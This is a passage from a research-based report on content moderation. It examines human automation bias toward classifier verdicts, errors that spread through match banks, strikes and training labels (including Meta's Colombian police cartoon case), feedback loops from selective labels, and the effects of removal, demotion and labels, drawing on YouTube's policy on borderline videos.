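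When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by 22% more on average if they believed the suggestion came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the suggested grade was too generous, its supposed source made no statistically detectable difference.

The teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most didn't want to use AI for grading. The extra deference was strongest among younger, more educated teachers who were confident with technology. This fits the better results of the sceptics in the American experiment, since in both experiments the people most comfortable with the technology were the most likely to miss its mistakes.

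If moderators behaved the same way, they would defer to a classifier more when it wrongly flagged a post for removal than when it wrongly cleared one, so their mistakes would lean towards wrongful removals. Nobody has tested this on moderators, and it may not apply to them, because a harsh grade may seem rigorous in a way that a removal doesn't.

### Suggestions that help and mislead

In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to moderation, in which people decided who was right in disputes between customers and businesses. They took 100 real disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site, and made versions that differed by one cue, such as an appeal to the platform's rules, a threat or an offer of compensation. Fifty participants, none of them professional moderators, each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the business to strong support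 for the customer. Half of them also saw a recommendation with reasons, supposedly from an AI.

Without recommendations, five of the ten cues shifted judgments towards the merchant, often even when the customer had used the cue. Li and colleagues measured each shift as a standardised effect, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The recommendations reduced the effect of threats from 0.46 to 0.21, and technical language no longer had a significant effect. But the effect of appealing to the rules rose from 0.24 to 0.52.

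The recommendations also created a bias that hadn't been significant before. Participants became more favourable to merchants in disputes where one side cited an outside source, even though the researchers had inserted only an empty link. One participant said the citation seemed more trustworthy because the AI had verified it, but the AI hadn't. A moderator could make the same mistake and assume that software has already checked a claim, a source or an account's identity.

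The exact effect sizes should be read with some caution, because the paper gives the same test statistic for three different comparisons, and it doesn't fit two of the reported effects. A more basic limit is that the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, using the majority verdicts and best arguments of the site's volunteer reviewers. The experiment therefore shows how good advice changes people's biases, but not how often they accept bad advice.

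### Are overseers right only half the time?

The figure that Kennedy and colleagues took from the European Commission, that overseers are right only about half the time, is probably a misreading.

The experiment behind it comes from *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people in Germany and Italy do timed sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. They used the results to train AI models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models used neither.

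Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicant they picked performed well. About a third worked alone, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. This figure doesn't show how often the overseers were right. With two applicants to choose from, someone tossing a coin would agree with the AI half the time, so the advice had little influence on most choices. A summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the project, states that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

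Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Because they often overrode it, they earned no more than people who worked alone.

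The study still gives reason to doubt human oversight. Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which was biased. Those working without AI slightly favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no gender preference, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Biased advice can thus change the overall pattern of decisions even when people reject it nearly half the time, because the bias is always in the same direction.

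Participants' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one, so the AI's bias added to their own. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals explained how they made such decisions. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Where the bias is weaker

The research on automation bias is mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't, although their list of nine includes one study twice. Most of the studies that found it used either online workers with no stake in the task, such as people paid to guess whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts doing something unrelated to their jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

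A count like this treats small and large studies alike. It also can't separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, because most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is in front of them. The Greek teachers were experts doing a familiar task but still deferred to the AI's harsh grades, so expertise probably reduces automation bias without removing it.

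The best-known evidence from real work is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied staff at a US child-welfare hotline who decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer system gave each case a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

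These staff knew what the caller had reported, which the scoring tool didn't use, so they had independent grounds for doubting a score. Many moderators lack this advantage. If they see only a post's text and a classifier's rating of that same text, they have less evidence for doubting the rating. Showing them the conversation around a post, or the meaning of a local phrase, could help them catch more mistakes because the classifier may not have had that information.

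### From tables and grades to posts

Many moderation decisions have no right answer, unlike emissions tables and checklists. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators of large Reddit forums disagreed about 13% and 23% of comments. In both studies, 25% to 30% of the new judgments also differed from what had happened to the comment. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) found that ordinary users, AI systems and professional moderators apply different thresholds to uncivil comments. When a moderator disagrees with a classifier, the moderator may be correcting an error or applying a different standard.

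Automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case when people disagree about what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's rules on human oversight, makes this point about hiring. If people dispute what the fair outcome would have been, nobody can easily show that a machine's output led the overseer away from it.

One Oversight Board case shows that automated systems can repeatedly flag a post that breaks no rule, and that human reviewers can still reach a different judgment. Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One human reviewer found a violation and another found none. Meta's experts decided that the video broke no rule, and the Board agreed in 2024.

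Moderators' working conditions probably make deference more likely than it was in the experiments. Participants in the emissions experiment did only ten tables, spending an average of 48 seconds on each after the first three. Moderators work long shifts, often on upsetting material. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, points out that software handles the easier cases first, so people tend to get the most complex and distressing ones. These are also the cases in which people rely on AI most.

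On the other hand, moderators do this work as their job, they learn how a classifier tends to behave, and some know a language or community that it handles far less well. The experiments are good evidence that the way a platform presents a verdict can change what people decide, but they don't establish how large the effect is for a moderation team. It could be larger or smaller than in the experiments, and it surely differs between obvious spam and a disputed political joke.

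### Changing how people review

No single change is likely to fix this. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a literature review in the *Weizenbaum Journal of the Digital Society*, identifies 14 factors that influence whether people are meaningfully involved in semi-automated moderation. Mahlow stresses that people matter in the design and training of these systems as well as in individual decisions. For example, a better review screen doesn't help with a post that a badly designed classifier never sends to a reviewer.

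#### Judging before seeing the score

The best-supported change is to hide the machine's verdict until the reviewer has made a decision. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people who formed their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation used AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions, while people who saw the recommendation first relied on it more. A platform could ask the reviewer to choose "keep" or "remove", then reveal the classifier's verdict and send the post to a colleague if the two differ.

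Even when the score is hidden, reviewers who know that 80% of the posts in a queue break the rules will suspect every post they open. Mixing in unflagged posts would weaken this cue and also turn up some violations that the classifier missed.

Both changes take time. If judging first makes each review take 10% longer, a team that was just keeping up will fall behind by about 9% of its posts every day. Hiding the score on a random tenth of posts would add a tenth as much time, and would let the team measure how much the classifier's verdict influences reviewers. If reviewers agree with the classifier 92% of the time when they see its verdict and 84% of the time when they don't, then seeing it accounts for eight percentage points of their agreement.

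#### Planting known errors

A platform can also add posts with deliberately wrong verdicts to the queue and see which reviewers catch them. This helps because real errors are hard to count. If a classifier is wrong about 2% of posts, a reviewer who checks 400 a day sees only about eight wrong verdicts, and the platform doesn't know which ones they are.

Even planted errors give only a rough measure unless there are many of them. If a reviewer misses 10 out of 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. The results are therefore safer for assessing a team or a screen design than for ranking individual reviewers. Planted posts also need answers that everyone accepts, so they test reviewers' attention better than their judgment in disputed cases. The platform must keep decisions about planted posts from affecting real users or entering the recommender's data.

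It's less clear that planted errors make people more careful. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading deliberate mistakes through a task, but they left this for future research. In their experiment, people who started with three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors. But nobody told them the suggestions were wrong, so prompt feedback might work better.

#### Making agreement and disagreement equally easy

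If rejecting a verdict takes more work than accepting it, some reviewers will accept verdicts they doubt. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group only judge whether suggestions are right and another correct those the first group rejects. On a moderation screen, accepting and rejecting could each take one click, and a colleague could later work out which rule applies.

The evidence for making it equally easy to accept or reject a verdict is weaker than it first appears. When corrections took extra effort in the experiment, reviewers made fewer of them, but they also made fewer mistaken ones, and overall accuracy didn't fall. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, making rejection slightly harder might even reduce total errors, because reviewers would overturn fewer correct verdicts. The case for equal effort depends on what the platform wants from review. If it wants to find where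 the classifier goes wrong, reviewers who silently accept doubtful verdicts hide the information it needs.

#### Giving reasons

Explanations are a popular remedy, but they may not help. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The content of the reasons can still matter, since Li and colleagues found that reasons against one party moved participants towards the customer, while reasons in favour of a party had no significant effect. Participants said that criticism exposed flaws in an argument and made them consider the other side. A review screen could show the best argument against the classifier's decision, although the experiment measured which side people supported, not whether they were right.

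#### Panels for disputed cases

Several people can judge the same post, but doing this for every post takes a lot of work. Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a tool for Reddit's volunteer moderators, to find the posts where having several judges matters most. It uses past decisions to predict how each moderator on a team would vote. When it predicts disagreement, it recommends a panel, and the majority decides. In the voting design, moderators can't see how others voted until they have voted.

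Koshy and colleagues tested the predictions on two sets of comments. On a large public dataset of toxic comments, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, in which online workers applied a real rule from the forum r/ChangeMyView, 60% of cases had to go to panels to get a similar result. In both tests, using Venire to choose cases for panels improved consistency significantly more than choosing them at random.

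With panels of three, 100 cases take about 167 reviews if a third go to a panel, 220 if 60 do, and 300 if all do. Even the first option takes two-thirds more reviews than having one person judge each case, so a platform with a backlog would have to weigh consistency against delay.

How much a panel helps also depends on how the team is divided. If 80% of a team would remove a post, a randomly chosen moderator will keep it 20% of the time, and a panel of three about 10% of the time. If the team is evenly split, the panel's decision is as random as one moderator's. An even split usually means that the rule is unclear, and rewriting it would help more than another vote.

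Panels make decisions more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Three moderators who have seen the same wrong score may all agree with it. Venire could introduce a similar problem, because its early designs included a button that showed how the model expected the team to react. A panel is a much better check on the classifier if its members vote before seeing any prediction about the post or each other's reactions.

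## Turning one decision into a rule or a training label

Platforms reuse many of their reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who removes a picture may also add it to a match bank, a store of digital fingerprints of banned items, and software then acts on every copy. The decision may become a training label, which changes how a classifier treats similar posts. It may also count as a strike against the account, and enough strikes limit what that person can post. This saves a lot of work when the decision is right, but a mistake can also affect copies, similar posts and the person's account, so the harm no longer depends on how far the original post would have spread.

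### How a match bank works

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, explained the usual method in a comment to the Oversight Board. Software converts a banned image into a string of characters called a hash and compares it with the hashes of other images on the platform. Small changes, such as adding a watermark or rotating the picture, don't prevent a match, but laying text over it may.

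A hash carries no information about why somebody posted an image. The reason matters a great deal for a photograph of a massacre, which one person may post to praise the killers and another to report the crime. Images of child sexual abuse are generally illegal whatever the context, so the reason for posting them hardly matters.

Meta has many banks, each for a particular rule or part of one. A match can lead to removal or a warning screen, or it can protect an image that reviewers have already approved. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts.

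### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the National Police and showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground. The caption, "Bolillo y Pata", means "Baton and Kick".

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer's mistake led to an automated removal. The reviewer wrongly added the cartoon to an image bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, 16 months after a user posted the cartoon in a comment, software matched it to the bank and removed the comment, which had received three views and no reports. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under its rule against violence and incitement instead, although the cartoon broke neither that rule nor the one on criminal organisations.

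Software also removed the same image from other people's posts. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%). But each successful appeal restored only one post. The image stayed in the bank, so software kept removing other copies. The reversals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time the comment was removed, but a month later nobody had reviewed the bank entry. Meta fixed the problem, restored the remaining posts and canceled the strikes only after the Board selected the case.

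Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals. If one in 20 affected users appealed, 215 appeals would mean 4,300 removals, but the true proportion who appealed is unknown.

The error spread because software copied it, which can happen however unpopular each copy is. Loop gain has little to do with this failure, since a comment with three views in 16 months had almost no reach left to lose.

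Human review failed to keep the image out of the bank. Meta said that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this type of bank, so either the check didn't work or both reviewers made the same mistake. The Center for Democracy & Technology worried that reviewers may be more inclined to remove a post if they know it matches banned material. In this case, the reviewers who handled the appeals nearly always got the answer right, but their decisions had no effect on the bank.

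### What Meta has built since

The Board asked Meta to recheck banked items that attract many successful appeals, to set time limits for removing mistakes from banks, and to publish error rates for each content policy.

Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, described an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of its teams used. It pauses action on a banked item after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals. Meta didn't give the thresholds, but even a simple rule could work well. Suppose the pause starts if at least five of the first ten appeals succeed. With a 98% success rate, the cartoon would almost certainly have triggered it. If reviewers wrongly grant 5% of appeals about an image that breaks the rules, and decide independently, the chance of a mistaken pause is about 1 in 16,000.

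Meta (2023) added that for some types of violation, at least three reviewers now had to agree before an item entered a bank. It also planned to automate the removal of entries after successful appeals. By the end of 2024, Meta had a system that detects when a banked item matches many harmless posts and suspends action on that item. Staff are expected to review the item within 36 hours. According to Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), the system covers everything in the company's banks for dangerous organisations, the category that included the cartoon.

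The automatic pause is the most important improvement. In 2022 Meta already had an alert, but removals continued until somebody responded to it. An automatic pause keeps the posts up in the meantime. The pause can't help much with an image that few people post, because a few wrongful removals don't look like a spike.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated in June 2026, lists the work on rechecking as complete and the work on time limits as in progress. Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could mislead because a later stage of review may correct an earlier mistake. That argument doesn't fit the cartoon case well, since the later stage corrected 210 removals without correcting their cause. Without the error rates, outsiders can't tell how well the new system works.

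### Penalties that follow the account

An account penalty extends the effect of one decision to posts the person hasn't written yet. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) warns that automated enforcement is so fast that violations can accumulate and get an account disabled.

Strike systems also magnify differences in error rates. For example, three strikes in a year might lead to a restriction, and two people might each post 200 harmless items a year. If software wrongly removes 0.2% of one person's posts, that person has about a 0.8% chance of a restriction. If it removes 1% of the other's, perhaps because it handles their dialect badly, the chance is about 32%. An error rate five times as high makes a restriction about 40 times as likely.

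Meta has softened this in two ways. Since late 2024, people who break a less severe rule for the first time get a warning instead of a strike, and they can clear the warning by completing a short lesson about the rule. Meta also removes some ambiguous posts without penalising the account. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) reports that Meta removes certain symbols associated with hate groups without a strike if the post has no caption or context. That's a reasonable compromise, but the Board also found that Meta lacked detailed data on how it enforced its rules on symbols. Neither change helps someone whose harmless posts Meta keeps removing for supposedly clear violations.

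### How wrong labels survive retraining

A wrong training label is harder to undo than a wrong entry in a match bank. An engineer can delete the entry, but the label's influence is spread through the model, so correcting it means finding the label and retraining.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. One team of reviewers catches 80% of the errors and another, perhaps under more time pressure, catches 40%. Both teams uphold all 800 correct flags.

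| | Careful team | Hurried team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags reversed | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags upheld | 40 | 120 |
| All flags upheld | 840 | 920 |
| Share of upheld flags that are wrong | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Classifier's apparent accuracy on flagged posts | 84% | 92% |

The classifier was right on 80% of the posts it flagged. Its measured accuracy is higher with the hurried team because every error a reviewer misses counts as a success, so a manager who watched only this figure would prefer the worse reviewers.

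If the 120 wrong labels are scattered among many kinds of post, the model can largely average them out. But suppose all 200 wrong flags are on posts that quote a slur to condemn it. The careful team labels 20% of these posts as violations, and the hurried team labels 60%. If each team's labels are used to train a new model that learns those proportions and flags anything with at least a 50% chance of breaking the rules, the careful team's model will stop flagging such posts, while the hurried team's model will flag them all again.

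In the next round, the hurried team again reverses 40% of the wrong flags, and the new labels again teach the model that 60% of such posts break the rules. The error doesn't grow, but it never goes away. More generally, if reviewers catch a share *c* of a recurring error and the model flags posts above a probability *t*, retraining removes the error only when

1 − *c* < *t*

A small change in review quality can therefore have a large effect if it moves the labels across the threshold. If reviewers also defer more to a classifier as its apparent accuracy rises, *c* will fall and the error will become harder to remove. Real training sets mix labels from many periods and sources, so the effect would rarely be this sudden.

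### Whose judgment the labels record

Labels can also be consistently wrong because of who supplied them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that tweets with features of African American English tended to have higher toxicity ratings in widely used collections of labelled tweets. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators who were told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive, which suggests that some of the ratings came from misunderstanding rather than a considered standard.

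In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that annotators who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. These studies used research annotators rather than a platform's trained moderators, so they show that the bias can enter through labels but not how large it is in any company's system.

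### Learning only from reviewed posts

Even perfect reviewers label only the posts they see. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, bail, a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether that defendant will miss the trial. In moderation, reviewers may see only the posts that a classifier or a user flags.

If two languages each have 1,000 rule-breaking posts and the classifier finds 80% of them in one language and 20% in the other, the records will show 800 violations in the first and 200 in the second. The first language will seem to have four times as many violations. If engineers then treat every unflagged post as harmless, they will also train the next classifier to accept posts like the 800 violations missed in the second language.

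*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses what can happen when a system also uses such records to decide where to look next. In a simple version of the model, police patrol one of two neighbourhoods each day. The chance of visiting a neighbourhood equals its share of recorded crimes, and the police add a crime to the record only if they find one there.

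Let *x* be neighbourhood A's share of the records, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A or B. The expected number of new records per day is then

A: *xa*  B: (1 − *x*)*b*

If crime is equally common in both places, the system doesn't tend to correct a skewed start. If A starts with 20 records and B with 10, A will on average keep getting two-thirds of the patrols. If crime is even slightly more common in A, its share eventually approaches 100%, though this can take a long time. Suppose A and B start with ten records each, and patrols find crime on 12% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. Ignoring chance, A gets 72% of patrols after about 31,000 visits, compared with the 55% its crime rate would justify.

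Ensign and colleagues showed that discounting crimes found in the place that gets more visits fixes the problem. If police add a crime in A to the record with probability 1 − *x*, and one in B with probability *x*, the expected additions become *x*(1 − *x*)*a* and *x*(1 − *x*)*b*. Their ratio is *a* to *b*, so the shares settle at the right level. Crimes that residents report also weaken the runaway effect, but they don't remove it and can introduce their own bias. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) showed in simulations modelled on Bogotá that a system trained only on victims' reports can still misdirect police if people in some districts report less often.

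The urn-like feedback in the policing model, where each find attracts more searching, partly applies to moderation. Review staff are limited, so attention to one language or topic leaves less for others, and reviewers can't find violations in posts they never see. User reports help, but users differ in how readily they report, so Meta's shift towards relying on them won't necessarily make its data more balanced.

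Moderation differs from the policing model mainly because moderators also record when a flagged post is harmless, while the policing model records nothing when a visit finds no crime. A classifier trained on both kinds of label can learn that 12% of reviewed posts in one group break the rules and 10% in another, regardless of how many it sees from each. This removes the main cause of runaway growth, as long as reviewers keep seeing some posts from both groups. If they stop seeing posts from one group, the classifier's mistakes about that group may persist indefinitely, though they are less likely to grow without limit. The policing model fits better if a company decides where to hire reviewers or build classifiers by counting the violations it has already found.

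People also change how they post to avoid enforcement. The Oversight Board lists examples such as writing "unalive" for death or using a watermelon emoji to refer to Palestine. Old labels gradually become a worse guide to current posts, and the posts the classifier misses are the ones that would improve it most as training data. In April 2026 Meta agreed to audit the training data for its hate speech rules and update it with examples of emojis in all languages.

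### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

Business for Social Responsibility's 2022 review of Meta's conduct during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine shows how an uneven choice of tools can affect one group in several ways. The consultancy found that Meta had a higher rate of proactive detection in Arabic and wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, while it more often left up violating Hebrew content. It attributed the difference to unintentional bias rather than deliberate policy.

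The findings about errors are stronger evidence of bias than a higher detection rate, which could also occur because violations are more common in one language. Groups such as Hamas, for example, are on the terrorism lists that Meta enforces. The review also found that Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect, and that wrongful removals led to strikes that reduced people's visibility. A contractor's employee, working from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, added #AlAqsa to a block list. That one mistaken entry hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from hashtag searches, affecting everyone who used the name.

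Meta later built a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, but in October 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company wasn't using it on Instagram comments because it had too little data to work properly. We would expect this from selective labels, since a language with little past automated detection also has few labels for training a classifier.

The Oversight Board reports that after the war began that month, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. This caught more violations but also removed many harmless posts about the conflict. If engineers had used those removals as training labels without checking them, the classifier could have learned to remove similar posts even after the temporary change ended. There is no public evidence that this happened.

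It is still difficult to check whether the imbalance has gone. Business for Social Responsibility recommended tracking how much content attacks people because of particular characteristics, such as being Jewish or Muslim, but Meta decided in the second half of 2024 not to do this, citing limited resources.

### Data problems that surface late

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied a broader version of this problem in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses, such as detecting cancer or landslides, in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They defined data cascades as compounding events in which problems with data cause harm later on. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% two or more in a single project.

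Interviewees reported that their organisations rewarded people more for building models than for collecting and documenting data. Teams often discovered bad data only after deployment, when it was expensive to fix. These figures are self-reported and don't directly concern moderation, but the police cartoon case was similar in that the people who reversed the removals had the evidence of an error but other staff controlled the bank.

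Bad labels can also make a model's errors harder to detect, because engineers test models on labelled data too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. They also showed that correcting the labels could change which model scored higher. A platform that trains and tests on labels from the same hurried team could therefore give a higher score to a model that repeats the team's mistakes.

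### Giving decisions a limited life

#### Expiry dates

A platform could require someone to renew each match bank entry after, say, a year. This needn't be expensive. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites an industry database of terrorist material with 320,000 unique images and videos. Checking them all annually would take about 880 reviews a day, or two or three moderators who each review 400 items a day. Renewal matters most for political images and symbols, and is unnecessary for images that are illegal in every context.

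Training labels should carry a date and the version of the rule that the reviewer applied. When the rule changes, engineers can relabel or discard the affected posts instead of training the classifier on the old rule. Meta says it periodically removes mistakes from its banks, but it does not say how many it finds.

#### Appeals that correct the source

A successful appeal should restore the post and also change the match bank entry and the training label. Users' explanations could help reviewers find patterns in the errors. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and about 80% of the people appealing chose to give context. Of those who did, a fifth said they were raising awareness and a third said they were joking. People have a reason to offer excuses, so reviewers would have to check a sample of the answers before using them as labels.

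Appeals provide new evidence only if someone reviews the case afresh. In one Oversight Board case, about a video of the aftermath of a strike at Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital, Meta used a classifier score both to remove the post and to reject the appeal, with no human review. The Board has also asked Meta to stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions, a request Meta was still assessing in 2026. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposes that users should be able to appeal an image's inclusion in a bank and that moderators should be able to challenge it.

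#### Random samples of unflagged posts

Appeals can reveal wrongful removals, but not violations that nobody flagged. To find those, reviewers need to see some posts chosen at random. Violations are rare, so a random sample will contain few of them. If 0.1% of unflagged posts break the rules, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten violations and take one moderator 25 days to review at 400 posts a day. Finding ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

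Platforms can make better use of reviewers' time by sampling more heavily from languages and topics with few labels. They then need to record each post's chance of selection and weight it accordingly, so that a post with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 posts. Otherwise, the extra sampling would make violations in those languages look more common than they are.

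## Choosing between removal, demotion and a label

After someone has judged a post, the platform can remove it, demote it or attach a label that warns readers or adds context. Platforms also combine these measures. For years, Facebook both labelled and demoted posts that outside fact-checkers rated false.

Removal stops a post's views completely. Demotion makes each view lead to fewer further views, and the system collects fewer of the likes and shares that would have pushed the post up later. A label doesn't change the ranking by itself. It reduces a post's reach only if readers like and share the post less in response, and the recommender then ranks it lower.

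The loop model gives a rough idea of how much the choice matters. Suppose a post has 10,000 views when the platform acts, demotion halves the loop gain *g*, and a label deters a fifth of the people who would have shared the post, which cuts *g* by 20%. The table shows the post's final total views.

| Loop gain *g* | No action | Label | Demotion | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12,500 | 11,905 | 11,111 | 10,000 |
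| 0.5 | 20,000 | 16,667 | 13,333 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 35,714 | 18,182 | 10,000 |

At a gain of 0.2, most of the views have already happened, so the choice of intervention makes little difference. At 0.9, halving the gain prevents 91% of the further views because the reduction applies again in every round. Even the label prevents 71%. But a label can also attract attention. If it made people 10% more likely to share the post, the gain would rise from 0.9 to 0.99, and the post would approach a million views unless it ran out of audience first.

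### What removal leaves behind

Removing a post leaves its clicks in the recommender's logs. If 5,000 people watched a video about a miracle cure before the platform took it down, the recommender will offer them the most similar video still available. Engineers can delete the clicks only if their logs connect each one to the later removal.

Late removal also prevents few views, as the earlier figures on review delays showed. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined Facebook posts from around the time of the US Capitol riot of January 2021. On a page called "I Love My Freedom", posts that were later removed accounted for 91.5% of all engagement. Facebook took an average of 8.5 days to remove them, and the study estimates that the removals prevented only 6.2% of their potential engagement. Many of the posts may have been within the rules when they went up,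 so the delay may not have been due to slow review. Three-quarters of the removals, weighted by engagement, came after Facebook announced a new policy on 11 January.

An advantage of removal that doesn't depend on speed is that the author usually finds out. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) summarises a study of this by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Facebook scored comments on a continuous scale for how likely they were to break the rules, and hid or removed them depending on the score. This let the researchers compare comments that were nearly alike but were treated differently. People whose comments Facebook removed, with a notice, were less likely to post similar comments later. Hiding comments had no significant effect on their authors.

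The notice may explain the difference, since people can't learn from a penalty they don't know about. If so, a platform that demotes a post without telling its author gives up the chance to influence what that author posts next.

### YouTube's policy on borderline videos

The best-studied demotion policy began on 25 January 2019, when YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. YouTube's examples were videos that promoted fake miracle cures, claimed the earth was flat or made blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them by searching or following a link.

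YouTube asked human evaluators to rate videos under published guidelines and used the ratings to train the software that decides what to recommend. A fairly small number of human judgments therefore affected videos that no evaluator had watched. YouTube announced in June 2019 that watch time from recommendations of the demoted videos had fallen by more than 50%, and in December it raised the figure to 70%. It doesn't reveal which videos it demotes, so outsiders can't check these numbers directly.

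Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, measured the policy from outside YouTube. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and ran them through a classifier for conspiracy theories. At its standard threshold, the classifier flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial.

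The share of conspiracy videos among the recommendations fell from nearly 10% in late 2018 to a low of 3% around the start of June 2019, then rose, though not to its old level. Faddoul and colleagues also calculated the share with more weight on recommendations beside popular videos, because more people see those. By that measure, conspiracy recommendations were only 40% less common at the end of the study than when YouTube announced the policy.

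YouTube's figures and those from Faddoul and colleagues could both be right, because YouTube counted watch time and Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations. They collected the recommendations without logging in, so they couldn't measure what happened to people with a history of watching conspiracy videos, who probably see more of them.

The most useful finding is that the remaining conspiracy recommendations shifted to different channels. Ten channels accounted for more than 20% of them before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. Five other channels, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. The drop in the total explains only a small part of that rise. If the total fell by 70%, a group of channels with an unchanged number of recommendations would go from 0.5% to only 1.7%.

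YouTube thus seems to have demoted mainly by channel. This is efficient while a few known channels publish most of the conspiracy videos, but a channel that also publishes ordinary videos can escape demotion and gain the traffic that demoted channels lose. Faddoul and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for the rebound. Creators may have learned how to avoid demotion, YouTube may have replaced manual work with a less effective automatic process, or it may have relaxed its criteria.

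### Sharing on other sites

A video that YouTube stops recommending can still spread through links elsewhere. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) counted links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened.

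Sharing of the conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified fell by about 0.7% a day on both sites after the announcement. At that rate, sharing would halve in 100 days. Sharing of videos from a set of politically extreme channels fell by about 0.3% a day. Sharing of mainstream news videos rose, so the drop wasn't part of a general loss of interest in YouTube.

However, sharing of all videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories, including videos the classifier had not flagged, did not decline on either site. It rose by about 16% on Reddit.

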